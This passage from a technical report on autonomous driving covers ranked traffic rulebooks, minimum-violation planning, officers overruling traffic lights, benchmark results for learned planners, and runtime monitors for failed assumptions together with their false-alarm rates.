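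The choice of score matters most when the vehicle has to break the rule. If a 45 km/h speed limit scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that must exceed the limit gets the same score at 50 km/h as at 90. Multiplying the time above the limit by the largest excess speed gives 50 km/h a lower, and so better, score. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. Braking then still improves the score when a crash is unavoidable, a situation in which RSS no longer imposes duties.

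A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, though some rules may be unranked against each other. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-priority rule.

Three rules are enough to show how this works for the truck. The blockage score is 1 if the vehicle stays stuck. The clearance score is the shortfall from a desired gap of 1 metre, and the line score is how far the vehicle extends over the centre line.

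| Trajectory | Blockage | Clearance | Line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait behind the truck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0.6 m |

Suppose that blockage ranks above the other two rules, which have no ranking between them. Squeezing past is then better than waiting because it does better on blockage, even though it does worse on clearance. Crossing the line is better than waiting for the same reason. The order doesn't settle whether to squeeze past or cross.

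A developer can settle the conflict by ranking one rule above the other. If keeping clearance ranks above staying inside the line, the vehicle crosses the line. Under the opposite ranking, it stays inside and passes with less clearance. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority never reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already contained. A regulator could therefore publish a short common rulebook and let each country or manufacturer refine it.

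Each trajectory in the table breaks exactly one rule, so under any complete ranking of the rules, the vehicle breaks the lowest-ranked one. If that is the blockage rule, the vehicle waits until the truck leaves.

A real rulebook also needs a rule against collisions at the top, so that the ego vehicle lets oncoming cars pass before it crosses. Its designers must still choose whether to count all collisions equally or to give priority to avoiding blame. In one of Censi and colleagues' planning experiments, a car travelling at 9.5 m/s suddenly encounters two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in the oncoming lane and one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane. The car may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it cannot stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When avoiding blame ranked higher,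 it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. Ranking blame higher puts responsibility ahead of the severity of the crash, as RSS does.

nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

### Computing the least bad trajectory

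Minimum-violation planning searches for the trajectory that ranks best under such an order. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a need for "formally justifiable violation" of rules that a vehicle cannot always satisfy together. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) had already combined randomly sampled paths with a measure of how badly each one breaks a prioritised set of safety rules.

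A simple way to choose is to look for a trajectory that keeps every rule and, if there is none, to relax the least important rules first. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies this to a road with two parked vehicles and two pedestrians standing still. No trajectory satisfied every rule, but relaxing the minimum speed rule let the car through. The drawback is that twelve rules have 4,096 possible subsets to relax, and each attempt means solving another planning problem.

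*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) instead turns the whole ranking into a single number. In its example, which is close to the double-parked truck, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane.

| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined number |
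| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest, without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

A collision adds 32 to the total score, each level of lost progress adds 4, and each level of leaving the lane adds 1. The lane score never exceeds 3, so it cannot outweigh even one level of lost progress. The planner only has to find the lowest total.

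The scores are whole numbers because Halder and colleagues sort violations into bands. Without bands, even the smallest gain on a higher rule would justify any loss on a lower one. In the truck example, with clearance ranked first, one more centimetre of clearance would justify going much further over the line. Bands prevent this, but they also discard real differences. The trajectory in the table that gets furthest would win on exact scores, but it loses here because its advantage in progress falls within one band.

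How the planner measures a violation also affects whether the vehicle returns to its lane. If the lane score records only the largest distance over the line, returning promptly scores the same as staying on the wrong side. Halder and colleagues therefore combine distance with duration, so that the score rewards the recovery that graceful degradation requires.

The planner was tested with twelve ranked rules on 1,750 simulated scenarios. For each plan, it tries about 11,000 sequences of steering and acceleration over 20 rounds, narrowing the search as it goes. Each plan took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for a method that optimises the rules one after another. The slower method also found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios.

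A delay of 0.38 seconds hardly matters behind a parked truck, but for the van at the junction it would use up most of the half-second allowed for the entire response, and the ego vehicle would travel 5.7 metres during the delay. Halder and colleagues' simulated vehicle replans every 0.2 seconds, so the planner is still too slow, even on the workstation they used. It relies on a finite number of samples, so it may not find the best trajectory. It also predicts that other road users will keep their current velocity, which would be wrong for an oncoming car that accelerates.

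### When an officer overrules the light

Contradictory instructions need a different treatment, because the law often determines which one applies. The *Convention on Road Traffic* sets this order:

1. Instructions from authorised officials directing traffic take precedence over signs, lights, markings and traffic regulations.
2. Traffic lights take precedence over signs that regulate priority.
3. Signs, lights and markings take precedence over other traffic regulations.

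If an officer waves the ego vehicle through a red light, driving on is lawful because the red light no longer applies. This differs from breaking a lower-ranked rule in a rulebook, which still applies when the vehicle breaks it. A planner that scored driving on as a violation might hurry across the junction to keep the violation short. The software should therefore determine which instruction takes precedence and drop the overruled one before it ranks the trajectories. The rule against collisions should stay in force whatever the officer signals.

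To apply the order, a learned component must distinguish an officer from a pedestrian in a reflective jacket, and the system needs information on whom national law authorises to direct traffic. The component must also recognise which way the officer is facing, because this can determine who has to stop. Under the gestures that the Convention recommends to its member states, an arm raised upright means everyone must stop, while outstretched arms stop drivers in front of or behind the officer and any traffic that would cut across the direction the arms indicate.

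The component also needs memory, because an officer may lower the outstretched arm after giving the signal. A classifier that looks at single frames could then wrongly report that the order to stop has ended.

Finally, the system must account for the vehicle's position, because a raised arm doesn't require drivers to stop if they can no longer do so safely or are already in the intersection. The earlier limit on how far a vehicle may overrun the stop line should therefore apply only where the vehicle can stop clear of crossing traffic.

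Mistakenly recognising an instruction to stop usually delays the vehicle, but mistakenly recognising an instruction to go against a red light sends it into cross traffic. Developers should therefore require much stronger evidence before the system accepts an instruction to go than before it accepts one to stop.

When cones close a lane that the map shows as open, the conflict is about the current state of the road rather than which rule to follow. The Convention gives legal force to signs, lights and markings on the road, while a stored map only records what was there when it was surveyed. The system has to decide which input describes the road today, and the cones are usually more recent. It must still distinguish a row of cones across a lane from a stack left on the verge, and then find the intended path. If that path crosses a solid line and no temporary sign or marking permits this, the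 planner faces the same choice as it does behind the truck.

### Comparing the order with human judgement

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) asked 65 people to watch pairs of simulated drives through the same traffic and choose the more reasonable one. The dataset covers 1,682 pairs from 92 scenarios. A 14-rule rulebook, which experts had written without access to these data, matched the crowd's overall verdict on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank. The median participant agreed with that verdict 84.1% of the time, so a rulebook had little room to do better.

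*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test a rulebook that sorts 19 rules into groups and ranks the groups. Engineers can read and change this ranking, and it matched the crowd almost as often as a random forest, a standard machine-learning model, trained on the data (80.9% of cases compared with 82.3%).

However, the published orders differ on what to do about the truck. In Chang and colleagues' default order, progress ranks below both staying on the correct side of the road and keeping clear of other vehicles, so the ego vehicle would wait. In Halder and colleagues' example, progress ranks above staying in the lane, so the ego vehicle would overtake. The crowd's judgements cannot be used to settle this. Chang and colleagues had to leave progress out of the comparison because of limits in the data, which also contain no traffic lights or stop signs.

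Chang and colleagues present their order only as a baseline and find that people's priorities vary with the situation. When they tuned the order separately for each scenario, agreement rose to about 86%. That increase probably overstates the benefit, since they appear to have tuned and scored each order on the same comparisons.

One disagreement was over pedestrians who walked up close to the car. The default order favoured swerving to restore the clearance, but most participants wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians were the ones who had come too close. People seem to judge a violation partly by who caused it, which a score based on distance alone does not take into account.

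The definition of each rule also matters. Chang and colleagues tried a version of the correct-side rule that checks the centre of the car instead of its whole outline. This changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs and lowered agreement from 81% to 79%. Under that version, the ego vehicle could extend 0.6 metres over the line beside the truck without breaking the rule.

### Rule violations by learned planners

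Ranking traffic rules helps little if the planner hasn't learned them. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) ran planners through 5,800 simulated scenes, each built around one traffic sign. A planner passed if it obeyed the sign and reached its destination. The three standard learned planners passed in only 2.9–5.9% of cases, and simple car-following models in at most 9.0%.

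These planners had no explicit access to the signs' rules, and the scenes gave them an advantage for breaking those rules, for example by making a prohibited road the shortest route. Their low scores therefore show that ordinary training doesn't teach planners to obey traffic signs, a gap developers can correct. Smirnova and colleagues retrained one planner, PlanT-2, on examples of lawful driving and gave it the signs as input, which raised its pass rate from 5.9% to 72.3%. On a sample of the scenes, hiding the identity of the signs cut the rate from 72.8% to 15.4%, so the planner was using them.

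The retrained planner broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of scenes, but in another 24.7% it obeyed the sign and never reached its destination. Smirnova and colleagues gave it correct sign information, so errors in reading signs would add to these failures. They also tested one target rule at a time, without systematically combining rules, so the results don't show which rule a planner would break if it couldn't keep them all.

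Chang and colleagues scored several ranked rules together, using a search for failures. In near-accident scenes without pedestrians or cyclists, a simple rule-based driver and a driver trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) each broke at least one rule in more than 96% of runs. Counting only the runs with violations would have hidden a difference between the two drivers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights each rule by its rank, the learned driver averaged 0.25 and the rule-based driver averaged 0.47.

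Real vehicles also break rules. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitored 20 automated driving systems at a Chinese competition, where the cars drove on real roads among simulated traffic. Seventeen of the 20 illegally crossed lane markings, and more than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles. The organisers designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such systems break the law in normal driving.

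### Language models that read traffic law

The monitor in that competition used requirements that a language model derived from the text of Chinese traffic law. Jian and colleagues first match each of 310 legal provisions to the road features and conditions under which it applies. The model then turns the relevant provisions into lists of what the vehicle must and must not do. The method scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a measure of word overlap with lists written by people, where 1 is a perfect match. The best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39.

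This is a large improvement, but a requirement can omit a crucial exception and still share most of its words with the correct version, so people would need to check the output before a vehicle used it. Jian and colleagues also attached such requirements to more than 1,500 km of mapped roads. Preparing them in advance avoids waiting for a language model while driving, but the map won't include temporary obstacles such as a double-parked truck.

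*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys two ways of using retrieved law in a planner. Han and colleagues' system deletes every manoeuvre that would break a relevant rule. Behind the truck, this would rule out crossing the line even on an empty street. In Cai and colleagues' system, a language model interprets the retrieved law for the planner and separates binding law from advisory guidance. That distinction helps when a vehicle has to ignore advice, but the ban on crossing a solid line is binding, so finding the right provision doesn't settle whether the vehicle may break it. Jian and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may need to justify temporary deviations from the rules.

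### Who may set the order

Censi and colleagues worked for the developer nuTonomy, yet they argue that engineers should not choose the priorities that concern safety and liability. They want national and global regulations to set these priorities after an informed public debate, and manufacturers to decide the rest. Aptiv, nuTonomy's parent company, puts more weight on the developer's role. It argues in an article that automated vehicles must break certain rules to be safe, and describes a hierarchy of rules and common practice that the company itself encodes.

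Developers know best what their vehicles can do, but they also gain from faster journeys, while other road users bear part of the risk of crossing a centre line. Surveys of the public can leave out some of those road users. Helou and colleagues, for example, accepted only participants with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience, which excluded pedestrians and cyclists who don't drive. Such surveys can show where an order of rules looks unreasonable, but they are a poor substitute for a decision by an accountable authority.

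People disagree more about whether a vehicle should ever be designed to break the law. Chang and colleagues describe two real cases that show why. A Waymo vehicle swerved out of its lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it. A Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which Chang and colleagues interpret as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Few people would want the Waymo vehicle to stay in its lane, but a rule that lets vehicles break the law for a good reason could also allow what the Tesla did.

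A police officer can overlook a human driver's single decision to cross the line, but a developer who writes that decision into software makes it in advance for every vehicle in the fleet. This is a good reason for stricter control, though if full compliance were required, a driverless taxi would block the street behind every double-parked truck.

Legislators can remove much of the conflict by writing exceptions into the rules. British law, for example, lets drivers cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. Halder and colleagues propose that, where no exception exists, the vehicle should deliberately break a rule only if a safety operator or an automated checking system approves, and should otherwise carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre. An operator has time to approve a detour around a parked truck but not to respond to a rider who has fallen a few metres ahead,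 so someone has to decide which rule takes priority in such emergencies before the vehicle goes on the road.

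## How can a vehicle notice that an assumption has failed?

A ranking of rules helps only if the vehicle detects in time that it can no longer keep them all. A runtime monitor separately checks for failed assumptions or unsafe outputs while the vehicle drives. What it should measure depends on the failure. It can detect a van running a red light from the van's motion, and a faulty sensor from its disagreement with other sensors. An unfamiliar scene may produce no contradiction, so the monitor has to compare it with the training data.

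### Checking motion against assumed limits

The ego vehicle can calculate how hard the van would have to brake to stop at its line. At speed v and distance x, the answer is v² / (2x). For a van that keeps coming at 15 m/s, this gives:

| Distance from the stop line | Time until the van reaches it | Braking needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 2.7 s | 2.8 m/s² |
| 28 m | 1.9 s | 4.0 m/s² |
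| 20 m | 1.3 s | 5.6 m/s² |
| 14 m | 0.9 s | 8.0 m/s² |

If engineers assume that vans can brake at up to 8 m/s², the violation is certain only in the last row. An alarm at 4 m/s² comes a second earlier, but it also goes off for drivers who are merely braking late. Measurement errors also distort these figures. If perception overestimates the speed by 0.5 m/s and places the van a metre too close, the 5.6 m/s² in the third row becomes 6.3 m/s².

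The same kind of check works for any assumption that contains a number, such as the RSS limit on how hard the car ahead brakes. It needs no training data of its own and measures the violation directly. But it works only if the perception system has detected the van, as with the filters on learned planners.

### Cross-checks between instructions, sensors and the map

A vehicle that mistakes a traffic officer for a pedestrian cannot detect that the officer is contradicting the green light. However, a pedestrian standing still in the middle of a junction is unusual enough to justify slowing down.

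A monitor can check sensors by comparing two measurements of the same thing and testing whether ordinary error could explain the difference. Suppose a camera places a van 30 metres away and lidar places it at 34, with typical errors (standard deviations) of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. The 4-metre difference is about 2.7 times the typical error of the difference, so it would raise an alarm at a threshold of 2 but not at 3. If errors are normally distributed, healthy sensors exceed a threshold of 2 in about 5% of comparisons and a threshold of 3 in 0.27%. At ten comparisons a second, even the higher threshold gives more than one false alarm a minute for each tracked object. Engineers therefore usually require the disagreement to persist over several frames, which delays the alarm.

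A vehicle can run a similar check with a single sensor by looking for physically impossible jumps in a tracked car's position. A mismatch with the map may only mean that the road has changed. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that adding sensors just for monitoring is not always worth the cost. Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can miss the same dark object in heavy rain.

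### Recorded neuron activations

The network's own confidence is often unreliable when it is most needed, although relying on it would be simpler. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, note that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence when the input differs from their training data. One remedy is to run the network many times with random parts switched off and measure how much its answers vary. In an example they cite, each estimate took 128 runs, which is a lot of computation for a moving car. If the network misses an object, it may not produce a confidence score for that object at all.

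Other monitors look inside the network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, which Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) wrote for image classifiers, describes this method:

1. After training, engineers run the training images through the network again. At one layer, they record a 1 for each neuron that is active and a 0 for each that is not.
2. For each class, such as "van", they store the patterns from all correctly classified images.
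3. They add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most a chosen number of places. The result is the "comfort zone" of the class.
4. On the road, the network classifies an image as a van, and the monitor checks whether the new pattern is in the comfort zone for vans. If not, it raises an alarm.

Suppose a monitor checks five neurons against the stored pattern 10110 and permits one difference. It accepts 10111, which differs in one position, but raises an alarm for 01001, which differs in all five. Permitting more differences reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through.

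Later versions record more than whether a neuron is on or off. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) uses several bits per neuron to record the range in which its value falls. However, the survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the number of differing bits then no longer has a clear physical meaning.

TRIM, from 2026, also uses activations, but from several successive frames. It monitors CenterPoint, a lidar detector, for missed road users in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead. For each channel in the chosen layers, it calculates five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. A small network takes these statistics from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability of a miss.

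Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM on 150 recorded scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The detector had missed at least one road user in 15% of the 6,019 frames. To catch 95% of those frames, TRIM had to flag 76% of the frames without a miss as well, so only about 18% of the flagged frames contained a miss, compared with 15% if frames were picked at random. A version that used single frames had to flag 82% of the frames without a miss. At a more lenient setting, TRIM caught half of the frames with a miss and flagged 24% of those without one.

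Using several frames therefore helps only a little. TRIM also predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, although Yatbaz and colleagues note that this may be partly because some misses persist. They present TRIM as a lightweight additional signal, and these results would not support using it alone.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. If it has only seen sunny roads, it rebuilds a sunny road well and a snowy one badly. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned this into a monitor called SelfOracle:

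1. They train the autoencoder on images from normal driving.
2. They measure the reconstruction error of each image, which is the average squared difference between its original and rebuilt pixels.
3. They fit a gamma distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve, to these errors and choose a threshold that normal images rarely exceed.
4. While the car drives, the monitor averages the error over recent frames and raises an alarm when the average exceeds the threshold.

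In their example, the fitted curve has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 15 / 392 = 0.038. A threshold of 0.056 would give false alarms for 5% of normal images, and a threshold of 0.065 would do so for 1%.

The experiment used three networks that steer from camera images, on three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator. The networks had learned in good conditions, and the researchers then added darkness, rain, snow and fog until cars crashed or left the road. An alarm counted as a success only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

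The best version predicted 77% of failures. It gave false alarms in 4.6% of windows in normal conditions and in 12% of the failure-free windows when the weather was altered. (The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but its detailed results show 4.6%.) With the stricter threshold, detection fell to 56% and false alarms in normal conditions fell to 0.2%. Prediction still worked about six seconds ahead, but Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be because the weather worsened gradually. A van appears without that gradual change, so the system may not predict a failure as early.

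*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) used a similar monitor in the same simulator, with images from three cameras. The monitor predicted 80–94% of failures, depending on the driving network, with false alarms in about 10–15% of windows in altered conditions. Comparing these results with SelfOracle's is not quite fair, because DeepGuard did not have to raise its alarm four seconds ahead. The paper reports no measured warning time.

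Both monitors are better at detecting bad weather than danger. They can miss a vehicle running a red light on a sunny day because the scene is easy to reconstruct, and they can raise a false alarm in harmless fog because it is hard to reconstruct. More recent monitors therefore try to predict danger directly.

### Forecasting a safety measure

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, start from a safety requirement. In their driving example, the car must stay within 5 metres of the centreline, so the safety measure is the car's distance from the centreline minus 5, which is negative while the car is safe.

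1. The monitor collects the last three seconds of steering angles from the learned component, the safety measure over the same period, and the weather.
2. A forecasting network predicts a probability distribution for the safety measure over the next three seconds.
3. The monitor takes a pessimistic value from this distribution, for example one that the network expects the true value to exceed only 0.5% of the time.
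4. If that value is zero or more, it raises an alarm.

Forecasting violations requires no access to the inside of the steering network, which is useful when a supplier provides that network. The data came from 31 laps in the Udacity simulator, cut into 175 episodes. When alarms were based on the middle of the forecast, the best forecasting network caught 63% of violations, and 88% of its alarms were correct. When they were based on the most pessimistic value, it caught 98.5% of violations, but only about 60% of its alarms were correct. Each forecast took about 2 milliseconds.

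These results probably overstate the monitor's performance somewhat, since the network was trained on the earlier part of each episode and tested on the later part. The monitor can also warn at most three seconds ahead. For the van, the safety measure would be the gap between the vehicles, so this monitor would also depend on perception.

### Monitoring all the modules together

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) extends the idea to the whole driving system. Twenty times a second, its monitor reads the messages that the modules exchange, including detected objects, predicted paths, the planned trajectory and control commands. It combines the last five sets to estimate the probability of a crash within three seconds. It can therefore learn that a certain plan and a certain prediction are dangerous together, even if each looks normal on its own.

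After each round of training, EvoEye can also find the simulated scenarios in which its monitor was most wrong, run variations of them and retrain the monitor. On dangerous moments that the monitor had previously missed, this raised the F1 score (which combines the share of dangerous moments detected with the share of alarms that were correct) by up to 13.2 points more than choosing scenarios at random or searching for crashes.

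The main test, run before any such retraining, used Baidu's Apollo driving system in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, the ego vehicle crosses a junction while five other vehicles turn and cross. Apollo crashed in 99 of the 132 test runs. The table compares EvoEye with a simple time-to-collision calculation and with an autoencoder that uses the same messages. Cheng and colleagues set every threshold to give false alarms in about 5% of safe frames. The second-to-last column is calculated from their published precision.

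| Monitor | Dangerous frames detected | Crashes with an alarm beforehand | Crash-free runs with an alarm | Median warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to collision | 35% | 99 of 99 | 33 of 33 | 1.1 s |
| Autoencoder | 23% | 82 of 99 | 32 of 33 | 3.7 s |
| EvoEye | 65% | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 | 2.8 s |

EvoEye is clearly the best of these at distinguishing dangerous frames from safe ones, and its median warning time of 2.8 seconds would often be enough to stop. But it raised an alarm in most of the runs that ended safely. With a threshold of 1%, false alarms fell to 4 of the 33 crash-free runs, but the monitor missed 35 of the 99 crashes.

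In a second scenario, in which cars cut in on a highway, EvoEye gave an alarm before all 25 crashes, with a median warning of 4.2 seconds. But it also gave an alarm in 42 of the 50 crash-free runs. The researchers labelled frames dangerous only in the last three seconds before a crash, so at least half of the first alarms before crashes came on frames labelled safe.

A check based on RSS detected only 2% of dangerous frames at the junction and none on the highway. This is weak evidence about whether RSS is a good driving rule, since RSS measures distances and doesn't predict crashes.

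### Why most alarms are false

Three-quarters of the junction runs ended in a crash, but serious violations are rare on real roads. Suppose that one occurs in 1 of every 10,000 driving minutes, and that a monitor detects 99% of them and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes. In a million minutes of driving, there are:

- 100 minutes with a violation, of which the monitor detects 99
- 999,900 minutes without one, of which 9,999 produce a false alarm

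Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. The vehicle gets a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes. For half of the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to occur only about once every 10,000 minutes.

It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is measured per frame or per minute. A monitor that checks 20 frames a second makes 1,200 checks a minute. If errors were independent, a 1% chance of a false alarm in any given minute would require a rate of about 1 in 120,000 per frame. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so the requirement is less strict than that, but 5% per frame is still far too high for a monitor that stops the car.

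Two independent monitors of the same quality would do much better. If the vehicle reacts only when both raise an alarm, it still detects 98% of violations, and about half of these joint alarms are real. But monitors that share a camera or training data are not independent.

The 1 in 10,000 is only an average, so context also helps in judging whether an alarm is real. If a van is 14 metres from its stop line and travelling at 15 m/s, a violation is almost certain, so an alarm is probably real. This favours checks that measure the violation directly over checks for unusual images.

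Developers can also accept more false alarms if the response is mild. Needlessly easing off the accelerator every 100 minutes is a small nuisance, whereas a needless emergency stop could cause a crash. Developers can also ignore errors that don't matter, such as failing to detect a car parked behind a wall. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests how well monitors prevent hazardous perception errors while ignoring harmless ones. Two standard classifiers reduced the hazard no more than a monitor that raised alarms at random, and they frequently disengaged the driving function.

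### Violations that nobody can detect in time

A vehicle can check some assumptions only after they have failed. The car ahead may be able to brake at 16 m/s², twice the assumed limit, but the ego vehicle cannot know this until the car does so. After a tenth of a second of such braking, the car has lost 1.6 m/s instead of the 0.8 m/s that the limit allows, and the difference may be hard to separate from measurement error. The ego vehicle may discover that the road is icy only when its tyres slip. A van behind a building breaks the rule before any sensor on the ego vehicle can detect it.

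In such cases, the vehicle has to keep a longer gap or drive more slowly beforehand. A monitor can still help by detecting early signs of trouble, such as near-freezing air. If an assumption is only that something will eventually happen, engineers have to add a deadline, as they do for recovery, before a monitor can check it.

### Input that is consistent but false

Someone might put tape on a 30 km/h sign so that the network classifies it as an 80 km/h sign. The camera image shows a sign and the lidar data show a flat board on a post, so the sensor data are consistent. If the altered sign activates the same neurons as a real 80 km/h sign, the activation monitor will accept it. An autoencoder will probably reconstruct it well too, because a few centimetres of tape hardly change the average error over the whole image.

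Mohseni and colleagues describe adversarial attacks, in which changes to an image too small for a person to notice make a network give the wrong answer. They classify deliberate manipulation as a matter of security, not safety. The distinction is useful for dividing up the work, but passengers need protection from both deliberate attacks and accidental failures.

The vehicle has the best chance of noticing a wrong speed-limit reading if it checks the reading against information from outside the image. The map may give a limit of 30, the road may be a narrow street with parked cars, and other traffic may be driving slowly. None of this is conclusive, but the vehicle should require more evidence to accept a higher limit because that is the more dangerous reading, as it should with an officer's signal to go.

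An attacker who knows how the monitor works can try to deceive both it and the network. Some deceptions involve no perception error. If someone in a convincing police uniform waves traffic into a junction, the vehicle correctly sees the uniform and the signal, and a human driver would probably obey too. The remaining protection is the rule against collisions, which applies whatever the person signals.

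### When the monitor and the component fail together

How much safety a monitor adds depends on how many of the component's own errors it catches, which its overall detection rate doesn't measure. Suppose a detector misses 1 van in 1,000 and a monitor misses 1 problem in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail for 1 van in 100,000. But if the monitor misses half of the vans that the detector misses, perhaps because glare affects both, both fail for 1 van in 2,000.

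Retraining changes those errors. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) measured the effect in the CARLA driving simulator. A neural network trained by trial and error drove the car, and a separate monitor without machine learning used lidar to trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the runs with the monitor active to see which crashes it prevented.

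In normal traffic, the second and fifth versions compare as follows:

| Crashes per 100 km | Second version | Fifth version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the monitor | 50 | 29 |
| Prevented by the monitor | 38 (76%) | 16.5 (57%) |
| Remaining | 12 | 12.5 |

Further training removed 21 crashes per 100 km, but almost all of these were crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the further-trained driver made the whole car less safe, increasing crashes with the monitor active by 18%. Averaged over all traffic levels, anyone who assumed that the monitor would remain as effective as before would have underestimated the crash rate by 39%.

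This simulated car drove very badly, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result only as proof that the effect can happen. The effect may be smaller in a mature system, or it may be larger because the errors that remain after long training are likely to be the unusual ones. The replays also left out crashes that false alarms might cause, such as rear-end collisions when the car brakes for no reason.

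Retraining the network affects each type of monitor differently. Recorded activation patterns become useless because the new network's neurons respond to different features, so engineers must record the patterns again. An autoencoder that reads only camera images works as before, but the images it flags may no longer be the ones on which the new network fails. A monitor like EvoEye was trained on the old system's messages and crashes, so it needs new examples of both.

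A lidar check on the van's motion needs no change when the learned component is retrained. Terrosi and colleagues' monitor was the same simple kind of check, yet it still became less useful after retraining. They conclude that developers must test the component and the monitor together after every retraining, which takes far more work than testing each separately.

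## What should the vehicle do once an assumption has failed?

An alarm prevents a crash only if the vehicle then responds suitably. The van running a red light leaves time only to brake, but most other failed assumptions leave more time and more choice. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, list recovery actions that range from briefly overriding the planner to abandoning the trip. On the road, the main options from mild to severe are:

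| Response | Violation it suits | New risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger margins | A nearby driver behaves erratically | Other drivers cut into the gap |
| Lower speed | A building hides cross traffic, or a signal is doubtful | Drivers behind brake late or overtake |
| Narrower operational design domain | A lasting loss, such as ice or reduced sensor range | The vehicle may already be on a road it should now avoid |
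| Remote human advice | Contradictory instructions, or a blocked lane | The answer comes late, or the operator misreads the scene |
| Pulling over | A lasting failure that leaves steering and perception usable | An impaired vehicle has to cross other traffic |
| Stopping in lane | The vehicle cannot safely reach the roadside | Others run into it or cannot get past |

Larger margins take time to build. A vehicle following another at 20 m/s needs ten seconds to widen its gap from 40 to 60 metres by driving 2 m/s slower. Braking can add margin sooner. Slowing gently from 15 to 10 m/s takes about two seconds and shortens the distance needed to respond and stop from 21.6 to 11.3 metres. But in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), experts discuss how staying behind another vehicle may pose little risk at first, while prolonged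 hesitation makes unsafe conditions more likely.

An impaired vehicle can keep driving if its operating domain is narrowed. Suppose dirt on the lidar cuts its range to 40 metres, and the vehicle needs half a second to respond and can guarantee braking at 4 m/s². The fastest it can drive and still stop for a stationary obstacle is then 16 m/s (58 km/h), at which it covers 8 metres before braking and 32 metres while braking. That is fast enough for many city streets but too slow for freeways. If the range drops while the vehicle is on a freeway, it has to reach an exit while driving far more slowly than the traffic around it.

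Remote advice suits the double-parked truck or an unclear lane closure, but a vehicle at 15 m/s covers 150 metres while it waits ten seconds for an answer. It therefore usually has to slow down or stop before it asks. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) study remote operators for privately owned cars and doubt that people can make up for all the system's weaknesses. An operator may have to act suddenly after a long period with little to do, perhaps while supervising several vehicles. The operator also sees the scene mainly through the vehicle's own sensors, so a problem caused by those sensors also affects the operator's view.

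### A learned channel and a trusted channel

The learned planner may be at fault, so a separate component must be able to carry out the response. In the Simplex architecture, described earlier as a way to enforce the RSS response, a simpler trusted channel takes over from the learned one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

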